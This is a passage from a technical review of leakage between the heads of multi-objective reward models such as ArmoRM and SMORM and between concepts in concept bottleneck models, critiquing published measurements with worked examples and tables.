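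Rating error is large enough to matter. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a successor data set, agreement between annotators on helpfulness was initially 0.465, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.791 after the researchers kept the three closest ratings of up to five and discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.428. But the errors may not be independent. Someone who misreads an answer will probably misjudge both its helpfulness and its correctness, which raises the correlation between the ratings.

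ArmoRM allows a better test because it has two helpfulness heads, one trained on human ratings and the other on GPT-4's. If both heads measure helpfulness, their scores should agree with each other more closely than the human-trained head's scores agree with those of the correctness head, which was trained on ratings from the same people. A researcher could check this on any set of answers, without new labels.

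Overlap between ArmoRM's heads would matter to anyone who treats them as separate goals. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small language model is trained on mixtures of two ArmoRM scores and tested on five, three of them unseen in training. If an unseen score has a correlation of 0.9 with a trained one, raising the trained score by one standard deviation should raise the unseen one by about 0.9 standard deviations, even if the model has learned nothing about what the unseen score is meant to measure.

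### An audit with doubtful labels

The most detailed audit of ArmoRM's individual heads is a forum post, which the forum automatically rejected under its rule against work written by or with the help of a language model. The post compares the heads' scores on 1,600 answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had a rank correlation above 0.7, and the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* reports 0.98 for the same two heads, which gives that figure some independent support. The other correlations don't appear to have a published replication.

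The post gives results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but ArmoRM's developers list no such heads. At least some of the post's labels must be wrong, and the output it labels as the safety head may be a different one.

This undermines one of the post's most striking comparisons. The post selected about 200 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 that differed by at least 2 points in helpfulness and at most 1 point in each other attribute. The supposed safety head picked the more helpful answer in 71% of them, and the helpfulness head did so in 67%. Even if the labels were correct, the gap would be only 8 pairs. If the heads disagreed on 40 pairs, for example, the split would be 24 to 16, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

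The selection also makes the task unusually hard. Helpfulness and correctness ratings are normally correlated, so a large share of the pairs that differ much in only one of them will contain rating mistakes. Even a perfect helpfulness head's scores would often not match these labels.

Another result in the post would be more troubling if the label is right. On 447 pairs of mathematics solutions, the safety head scored the correct solution higher 81% of the time. Neither solution is dangerous, so a safety head without leakage should not consistently favor either. The post treats a head's ability to pick the preferred answer as evidence that its name is valid, but here that ability would suggest leakage.

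The heads' weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, and the similarity between them explained 28% of the variation in score correlations across pairs of heads. The post attributes the rest to the trunk. But the weights and the features' covariance matrix S jointly determine every correlation, so the variation can't be divided between the weights and the trunk in this way. The 28% only measures how well the similarity between weight vectors predicts the correlations when S is ignored.

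### What the frozen trunk supplies

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is the closest scholarly check on ArmoRM's internals. It compares directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and finds cosine similarities from 0.34 to 0.95, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means orthogonal ones. It runs the same analysis on Skywork, a reward model with a single score, so the directions probably come from the trunk's features rather than from the weights of named heads. If so, the head weights could still be nearly orthogonal, because the features themselves move together when answers improve.

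Nadaf also listed the ten trunk components that seemed to contribute most to the reward for each concern. These lists overlapped by 43% to 67% in ArmoRM and by 82% to 100% in Skywork, a difference that Nadaf links to ArmoRM's multiple heads. But fitting heads to a frozen trunk can't reorganise it. By default, Nadaf also averages ArmoRM's 19 weight vectors into one direction. If the lists were made this way, they compare kinds of answers rather than heads. The natural baseline would be the one-score model that supplied ArmoRM's trunk.

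Such lists may be misleading. Nadaf's main result is that a component's apparent contribution to the reward didn't predict the effect of replacing its activity with its activity on the other answer. The average rank correlation was −0.03 for ArmoRM, but this test used only one answer pair for each of three concerns.

A head on a frozen trunk also depends on what the trunk retains. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of many reward models. One of these models, FsfairX, is probably the source of ArmoRM's trunk. A classifier trained on its features predicted whether an answer was harmful with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for two other reward models, so this trunk retains information about harm.

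The results for the other attributes are hard to interpret. FsfairX reached 69.8% on correctness, 68.8% on coherence and 90.8% on complexity. Two reward models from different families both scored 74.5% on correctness, about 72.5% on coherence and 90.9% on complexity. This close agreement suggests that their classifiers gave the more common label every time. FsfairX did no better than that, so its scores don't establish that a linear head can predict these attributes from its features. If the trunk represents them poorly, each head is more likely to rely on other features that correlate with its rating.

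### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

ArmoRM's trunk came from a model trained on overall preference, so it can't show how training separately on each concern would change the features. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, June 2026) provides evidence on this from 54 one-score reward models, built from six small language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Tanwar and Atanasova trained each reward model on helpfulness preferences, harmlessness preferences or both, using three random seeds per setup.

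They ranked neurons by average activity on the relevant data and kept the top 10%. The sets for the helpful and harmless models overlap by about 50%, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The shared neurons therefore make up nearly 7% of all neurons, although the paper reports below 5%.

The randomly picked neurons overlap by 30%, whereas two random selections of 10% from the whole network would overlap by only about 5%. The random selections kept each layer's share of important neurons, so the higher figure implies that these neurons are concentrated in certain layers. A neuron's average activity is also weak evidence of its function. Each helpful model started from the same pretrained network as its harmless counterpart, and neurons active on almost any text would rank highly in both. Comparing each set with the most active neurons of the original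 network would show how much of the overlap comes from reward training.

Tanwar and Atanasova then switched neurons off by setting their activity to zero. In the harmless models, removing the top neurons lowered scores on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly improved scores on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful models, it lowered helpfulness scores by 7 points and raised harmlessness scores by about 5. They conclude that the neurons for each concern also suppress the other.

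A simpler explanation that fits their tables just as well is that switching off neurons made the models' choices more random. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so more random choices would lower scores above 50% and raise scores below it. On all 17 RewardBench tasks, the accuracy of both kinds of model moved towards 50%. For example, the harmless models chose a refusal in 99% of cases that called for one and a real answer in 6% of cases that called for one. Without their top neurons, the figures were 71% and 33%. The neurons clearly matter, but the gains don't establish that they suppress the other concern.

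The comparison within the models trained on both concerns is more informative. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the researchers switched off each group.

| Neurons switched off | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Important for harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Important for helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Given the overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but its effect on harmlessness tasks is more than eight times as large. The models evidently rely on it heavily.

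To test whether shared neurons have the same effect in both settings, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the neurons' activity from a helpful model into a mixed one, then repeated this with a harmless model as the source. They scored a task +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, it was −0.04, compared with +0.09, a difference too small to conclude much from. At least for harmlessness, then, the same neurons can carry opposing signals in different models. A mask that selects whole neurons could not separate concerns that share neurons in this way.

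Every model had a single output, so these results do not measure leakage between heads. They do show that accuracy fell when one score had to serve two concerns, and in one family of models the loss shrank with size. The mixed models built on SmolLM2 were about 6 points less accurate than the average single-concern model at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend. The SmolLM2 figures are consistent with a narrow trunk causing the loss and a wider one reducing it, so the results may not apply to ArmoRM, which is nearly five times as large as the largest of these models.

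### The case for training the trunk together

Zhang and colleagues argue for the opposite of ArmoRM's design. Their system, SMORM, has one head for overall preference and several for attributes, and the gradients from all of them train the trunk. Its loss adds the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs to the squared error on attribute ratings.

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in robustness. When a policy trains against a reward model, its score can keep rising while its answers get worse. To detect this, they scored the answers with a second, stronger reward model that the policy never trained against. They also used prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. With 2-billion-parameter trunks, an ordinary reward model failed this test and ODIN's policies got worse during PPO training, while the stronger model's scores for SMORM's policies kept rising.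 With 7-billion-parameter trunks, the ordinary model no longer clearly failed, but SMORM still did best.

The preference head did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute heads. So most of the benefit of the attribute ratings came through the shared trunk, where they had improved the features. One concern can leak into another head by the same route.

The attribute heads' gain on RewardBench was uneven. The table breaks it down for the average of the heads on the 7-billion-parameter trunk.

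| Attribute heads | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 71.8 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 78.0 |
| Trained with a preference head | 94.4 | 61.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 |

The largest gain, 29 points, is in safety, although the heads predict helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and none has a safety label. The preference data may have taught the trunk to recognise safe answers, and the attribute heads may then have used those features. If the raters considered a proper refusal helpful, a more accurate helpfulness head would also score it higher, and this would not be leakage. If they did not, the heads got better at ranking answers by measuring their named attributes less accurately. RewardBench can't distinguish between these explanations.

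Joint training improved the attribute heads even when it added no new answers, so extra data was not the only reason for the earlier improvement. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the preference pairs from the attribute ratings themselves. The attribute heads' average rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. Both starting averages were near the 50 that guessing would achieve, so this is only modest evidence for sharing.

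An 8-billion-parameter SMORM model matched ArmoRM's average RewardBench score of 90.4, excluding the benchmark's older test sets. It used 20,000 answers with attribute ratings, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000. This is a strong argument for sharing features when a developer has few ratings and needs a good overall score.

The theory behind SMORM is less reassuring about individual heads. One theorem gives a lower limit on the average attribute score r_m in terms of the preference score r_s:

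r_m ≥ c r_s − ε.

The theorem assumes that the attribute ratings, taken together, correlate positively with preference. It also assumes bounded features, so a large enough ε makes the inequality true for almost any pair of heads. The inequality is therefore useful only when ε is small. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, for instance, preference scores of 2 and 1 guarantee attribute averages of at least 0 and −0.5, which doesn't show which answer has the better attributes. The lower bound applies only to the average, so one attribute can fall while the others rise.

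According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of head, given enough data. The theorem assumes that a single setting of the trunk is right for every head, so it does not cover the narrow trunk, where the best features for one head are wrong for another.

The assumption of positive correlation helps reconcile SMORM with the results on shared neurons. Helpfulness and correctness usually favor the same answer, so training on one can improve the features for the other. But when a request is dangerous, helpfulness and harmlessness often favor opposite answers, and Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models had only one score for both objectives. Separate heads remove that conflict at the output, but each head can still use features learned for another.

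A developer could combine the two designs by training the trunk jointly, freezing it, and then refitting the attribute heads on answers whose ratings vary separately. Refitting takes little compute, since ArmoRM's developers fitted all 19 heads on a CPU. Suitable answers are harder to find, because correctness alone explains nearly three quarters of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings. Answers rated much higher on one than the other are therefore scarce, and many of those ratings may be errors.

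## Concept bottleneck models, where leakage has been measured most closely

In image classification, researchers often have a true value for every concept in every example, which is rare for reward heads. They have used these values to define and test leakage scores and to argue about how much leakage matters.

Studies of leakage mostly examine the concept bottleneck model, the basic form of concept-based model. A concept encoder predicts named concepts from an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and a label predictor then predicts the species from those concepts alone. In an intervention, a user replaces a wrongly predicted concept with its true value, and the label predictor updates its answer.

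Concepts correspond to reward components, the encoder's outputs to reward heads, and the label to the total reward. The match fails in the second stage, because a decomposed reward network only adds its heads, whereas a label predictor is learned and can use any pattern in the concept outputs. If an energy head outputs R_3 + 0.001 R_2, the small collision-risk term hardly affects the sum, but a learned second stage could amplify it. Reward components also add up to the total by definition, while a list of concepts often omits something the label depends on.

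### Soft and hard concept values

Espinosa Zarlenga's review traces the discovery of leakage to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for concept encoders and found that an encoder can predict a concept accurately while using features that don't belong to it. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a label predictor that receives soft concept values can exploit information in them about other concepts or the label.

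A soft value is a probability such as 0.83, or the unbounded score behind it (a logit), while a hard value is just yes or no. Soft values leak more because 0.83 and 0.91 both mean "yes", so the difference between them can encode other information. With hard values, an encoder can pass on extra information only through its mistakes. For example, if a hard energy detector wrongly reports high consumption only in crowded corridors, its errors reveal crowding.

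A concept bottleneck model can reach high accuracy even when its concepts have little bearing on the label. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained models to identify an object's shape from concepts that described other properties of the scene. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, while two variants that restrict what passes from the concepts to the label predictor were right 24.2% of the time. Most of the ordinary model's accuracy therefore came from information outside the named concepts.

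Researchers disagree on whether hard values eliminate leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of it by construction, while *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* cites Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that hard values also leak, though less. Differences in training may explain the disagreement. A label predictor trained on hard predictions could learn to use information in the encoder's mistakes, but Parisini and colleagues train theirs on true concepts, which prevents this.

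Blocking the label's gradient from the encoder doesn't prevent leakage. In sequential training, the encoder learns from concept labels alone, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs. Parisini and colleagues note that such models leak about as much as models whose two stages train together. The encoder's uncertainty about one concept can depend on the rest of the image, and the label predictor can learn to use that uncertainty.

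### Two scores and a worked example

Parisini and colleagues separate two kinds of leakage. Write c_i for a true concept, ĉ_i for the encoder's output, y for the true label and H for entropy. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information an output carries about the label:

CTL_i = [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y).

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information two outputs carry about each other:

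ICL_ij = I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j)).

A negative difference counts as zero, and a model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts.

Suppose a hospital wants to review every trip when its robot's energy use or collision risk was high. The four cases below are equally common, and the model's collision output is perfect.

| True energy use | True collision risk | Review? | Energy output | Collision output |
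|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| Low | High | Yes | 0.4 | 1 |
| High | Low | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
| High | High | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |

Both outputs are always right when rounded to the nearest whole number. But the energy output is 0.1 only when the trip needs no review, so it determines the label completely. The label has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the true energy use removes only 0.31 bits. CTL for energy is therefore (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. CTL for collision risk is zero, so the model's average CTL is 0.31.

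The true concepts are independent, but the two outputs share 0.5 bits of information. The energy output has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the collision output 1 bit, so ICL is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1) = 0.41. Rounding the energy output would reduce both scores to zero.

A label predictor trained on these outputs could ignore the collision output and flag every trip with an energy output above 0.25. Its accuracy would be 100% until somebody corrected the concepts. Replacing 0.4 with the true value of 0 would make it miss every trip with low energy use and high collision risk, and its accuracy would fall to 75%.

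The example also shows a weakness of ICL. Because the score is the same in both directions, the clean collision output gets the same 0.41 as the energy output. The definition of leakage used for reward heads compares an output with the other concept's true value, so it identifies the energy output as the one that leaks. With continuous rewards, the ICL score could also change if energy were measured in kilojoules instead of joules, because rescaling a quantity changes its entropy.

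### How well the scores predict failed interventions

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores against the damage leakage does to interventions. They measured this damage as the accuracy gap between a model given the true concepts and a label predictor trained on the true concepts. In the hospital example, the gap is 25 percentage points.

They trained models with different amounts of concept supervision on three synthetic data sets, each with weakly and strongly related concepts, and on photographs of birds and of skin lesions. The correlation between CTL and the gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in all eight settings. For ICL, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant in five. For an older score, computed by training small networks to predict one concept from another's output, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Unlike CTL and ICL, the older score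 was also well above zero for hard models.

Both new scores predicted the gap less well when the true concepts were strongly related. On one synthetic data set, the correlation between ICL and the gap fell from 0.68 to 0.48. Reward components that rise and fall together would probably cause the same problem. The test also covers only one kind of harm, so a high correlation doesn't show that the scores detect every way in which an output can differ from the concept it is named after.

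Parisini and colleagues used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight could make training fail. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing concepts that the task label depends on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A label predictor too simple for its task had a similar effect in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the encoder stored the calculation the predictor couldn't do in the concepts. This could happen to reward heads too. Suppose a hospital considers a collision worse when the robot carries a heavy load, but the reward network can only add the outputs of a collision head and a load head. Training on the total reward would push the interaction into one of the heads.

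### A measure that is always zero for reward sums

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* proposes a different measure, the information that the outputs add about the label once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

To estimate leakage, the researchers train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the outputs. The estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' prediction losses. In tests on synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage, the estimates usually fell as leakage fell. Gradient-boosted decision trees gave steadier estimates than random forests or small neural networks. Some estimates on small data sets were negative, even though true leakage can't be.

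The measure fails in the hospital example. The true concepts determine the label, so the outputs add no further information about it, and the measure is zero even though CTL averages 0.31. It would also be zero for any reward defined as the sum of its recorded components, however badly the heads leaked.

For reward heads, a better quantity to estimate with two predictors is I(P_i; R_j | R_i), the information that head i's output adds about component j once component i is known. One predictor would estimate collision risk from true energy use, and the other from true energy use and the energy head's output. In the hospital example, the result is 0.5 bits for the energy output and zero for the collision output. This measure also detects the cross-talk that a correlation penalty creates, because the output x2 − 0.8 x1 and the true collision risk x2 together determine x1 exactly.

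### Four architectures on one benchmark

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which models sort drawings of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. Because a program draws each robot from a known list of body parts, every concept has a true value. In one version, the concepts cover only the six foot shapes that appear in training, but the test includes four others.

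They calculated CTL and ICL for four designs trained on this incomplete list. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a vector instead of a number. A probabilistic model uses a distribution over vectors for each concept. An energy-based model learns to detect concepts and predict labels together from one encoding of the image.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
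| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These scores come from one training run per design, so small differences may not mean much. The energy-based model's near-zero scores are misleading because, until somebody intervenes, it predicts the label from the image encoding without using the concepts. Hiding extra information in the concepts therefore wouldn't improve its predictions. A reward network with an unnamed path from the trunk to the total could also score near zero, even though its heads would no longer explain the total.

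Almudévar and colleagues measured the whole representation and found much more hidden information in this design. They calculated the share of uncertainty about properties outside the concept list that a model's representation removes, beyond what the true concepts reveal. On one set of synthetic scenes, this share was 47.1% for the energy-based model and 18.1% for the plain one, though the two were closer on other data.

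Information can also be present but of little use. Skirzyński and colleagues recovered the unlisted foot shapes from the concept embedding model with 99% accuracy when they trained a simple classifier on robots with those feet. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet reached between 30% and 90%. The model's own label predictor, which had also seen only familiar feet in training, made little use of the information.

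The benchmark tests whether a model relies on leaked information by replacing each selected output with the standard value for the model's own answer, "present" or "absent". The answers stay the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from discarding the rest of the signal. With concepts from the true labelling rule, this had no effect on the plain model, and substituting the true values raised accuracy on the affected robots by 25.4 points. With concepts labelled by another neural network, substituting the model's own answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and substituting the true values lowered it by 14.7, so most of the harm came from losing the leaked signal.

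The problem also appeared with photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% in a model with automatically labelled concepts, but raised it from 39.6% to 70.6% in a model with human-labelled concepts. This comparison used one run of each model.

### Squeezing out the extra information

To reduce leakage, Almudévar and colleagues propose an information bottleneck, a penalty on anything in an output that its own concept doesn't explain. For each concept, the penalty pulls the output towards a target that depends only on the concept's true value, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". Training also adds random noise to the outputs, which obscures small differences. A weight sets the penalty's strength.

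The table gives results for the object-shape task and for photographs of 200 bird species. Hidden information is the fraction by which the representation reduces uncertainty about unlisted properties that are relevant to the label.

| Penalty | Shapes: hidden information | Shapes: accuracy | Birds: hidden information | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
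| Weak | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

In the shapes task, the strong penalty removed all the hidden information but also three quarters of the task accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss isn't a defect, because the concepts never justified the lost accuracy. That is reasonable for someone who wants an explanation, but it doesn't help someone who needs the right shape. In the birds task, a weak or medium penalty barely reduced task accuracy, but the reduction in hidden information was also within the variation between runs. Concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8% under the strong penalty.

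For a continuous concept, the target is a multiple of the true value, so the penalty is a squared error. Reward heads trained on recorded components already have this kind of loss, which helps explain why hiding signals in spare decimals is mainly a problem for heads with looser training targets, such as yes-or-no labels or preferences. The remedy would not fix the energy head with the noisy meter, because that head already minimises its squared error and still leaks.

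### When leakage helps

In a June 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage in models with incomplete concept lists. A list that lacks "scales", for example, makes reptiles hard to recognise. The paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the extra part of the representation to contain whatever the label needs and the concepts lack. *Localization* requires the information about each concept to be in the part that an intervention changes.

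Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both by adding a loss that penalizes wrong labels predicted when every concept is set to its true value. The main example is a bird classifier with 22 concepts and 500 extra unlabelled units. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting concepts improved the classifier's accuracy further.

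The two models also used the concepts similarly. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the models' five most heavily weighted inputs matched, about as many as between two runs of the restricted model (4.5). Without the added loss, only 2.0 matched.

This is good evidence that a model can use unlisted information and still respond sensibly to corrections. It is weaker evidence for tolerating leakage in the named outputs, because the 500 units carry the extra information separately. A reward designer could similarly add a head labelled "other". If people value humour in an answer and no named head covers it, the "other" head could capture that preference and keep it out of the correctness head.

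In October, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, qualified the defence in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They prove that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model meets the localization condition exactly and comes as close as desired to sufficiency. The conditions describe what the representation contains but don't limit how the label predictor reacts when one part changes and the rest stays fixed.

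When the errors of two reward heads cancel, correcting only one head can make the total wrong. Suppose the true collision and energy rewards are −2 and −4, but the heads output −1 and −5, which still gives the correct total of −6. Correcting only the energy head changes the total to −5, and correcting the collision head as well restores it to −6. A loss that checks only the fully corrected state would not penalize the error after the first correction.

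Users rarely check every concept, so the model's performance after partial correction matters. Verghese and colleagues trained bird classifiers on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The June paper's loss made full correction safe on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections.

This share fell to 51.4% with an added penalty for each further correction that raises the error. The largest setback in each order fell from an average of 0.0054 to 0.0004, in units of the loss, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of what the label depended on, which is the setting in which leakage is defended as necessary.

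### A reward model built as a concept bottleneck

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) applied the design to language reward models in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. Their model scores an answer on ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and readability. Like ArmoRM, it adds the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. The concept scores are soft, with a predicted mean and variance, and the model is trained jointly on concept labels and preferences.

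GPT-4o labelled which of two answers was better on each concept. Labelling every pair is expensive, so the researchers tested ways to choose which labels to buy. Concept accuracy improved faster when they picked the labels expected to teach the model the most than when they picked at random, while preference accuracy stayed about the same.

The paper did not measure leakage between the concepts. When it discusses information leakage in its own experiments, it mostly means that a language model may have already seen the evaluation data. The newer Llama-3 8B probably had, and extra concept labels brought little or no improvement with its features. The paper acknowledges that bottlenecks themselves can leak but reports no score for it.

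Some of the conditions for leakage are present. The scores are soft, they are trained partly on the preference loss, and the model learns from only some of the concept labels. The score for a concept with few labels could easily come to encode whatever predicts preferences. But the researchers calculated the preferences as a linear combination of the ten concept labels, so the list is complete and there is no missing concept to leak into the scores.

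Laguna and colleagues could compute ICL from their existing predictions and labels. They could also replace the predicted concepts with GPT-4o's judgements and check whether the model's preferences become more or less accurate. Even a low ICL would need careful interpretation, because GPT-4o rated every concept. If it tends to rate more readable answers as more correct, the labels already mix the two concepts, and ICL measures only the mixing that the heads add.
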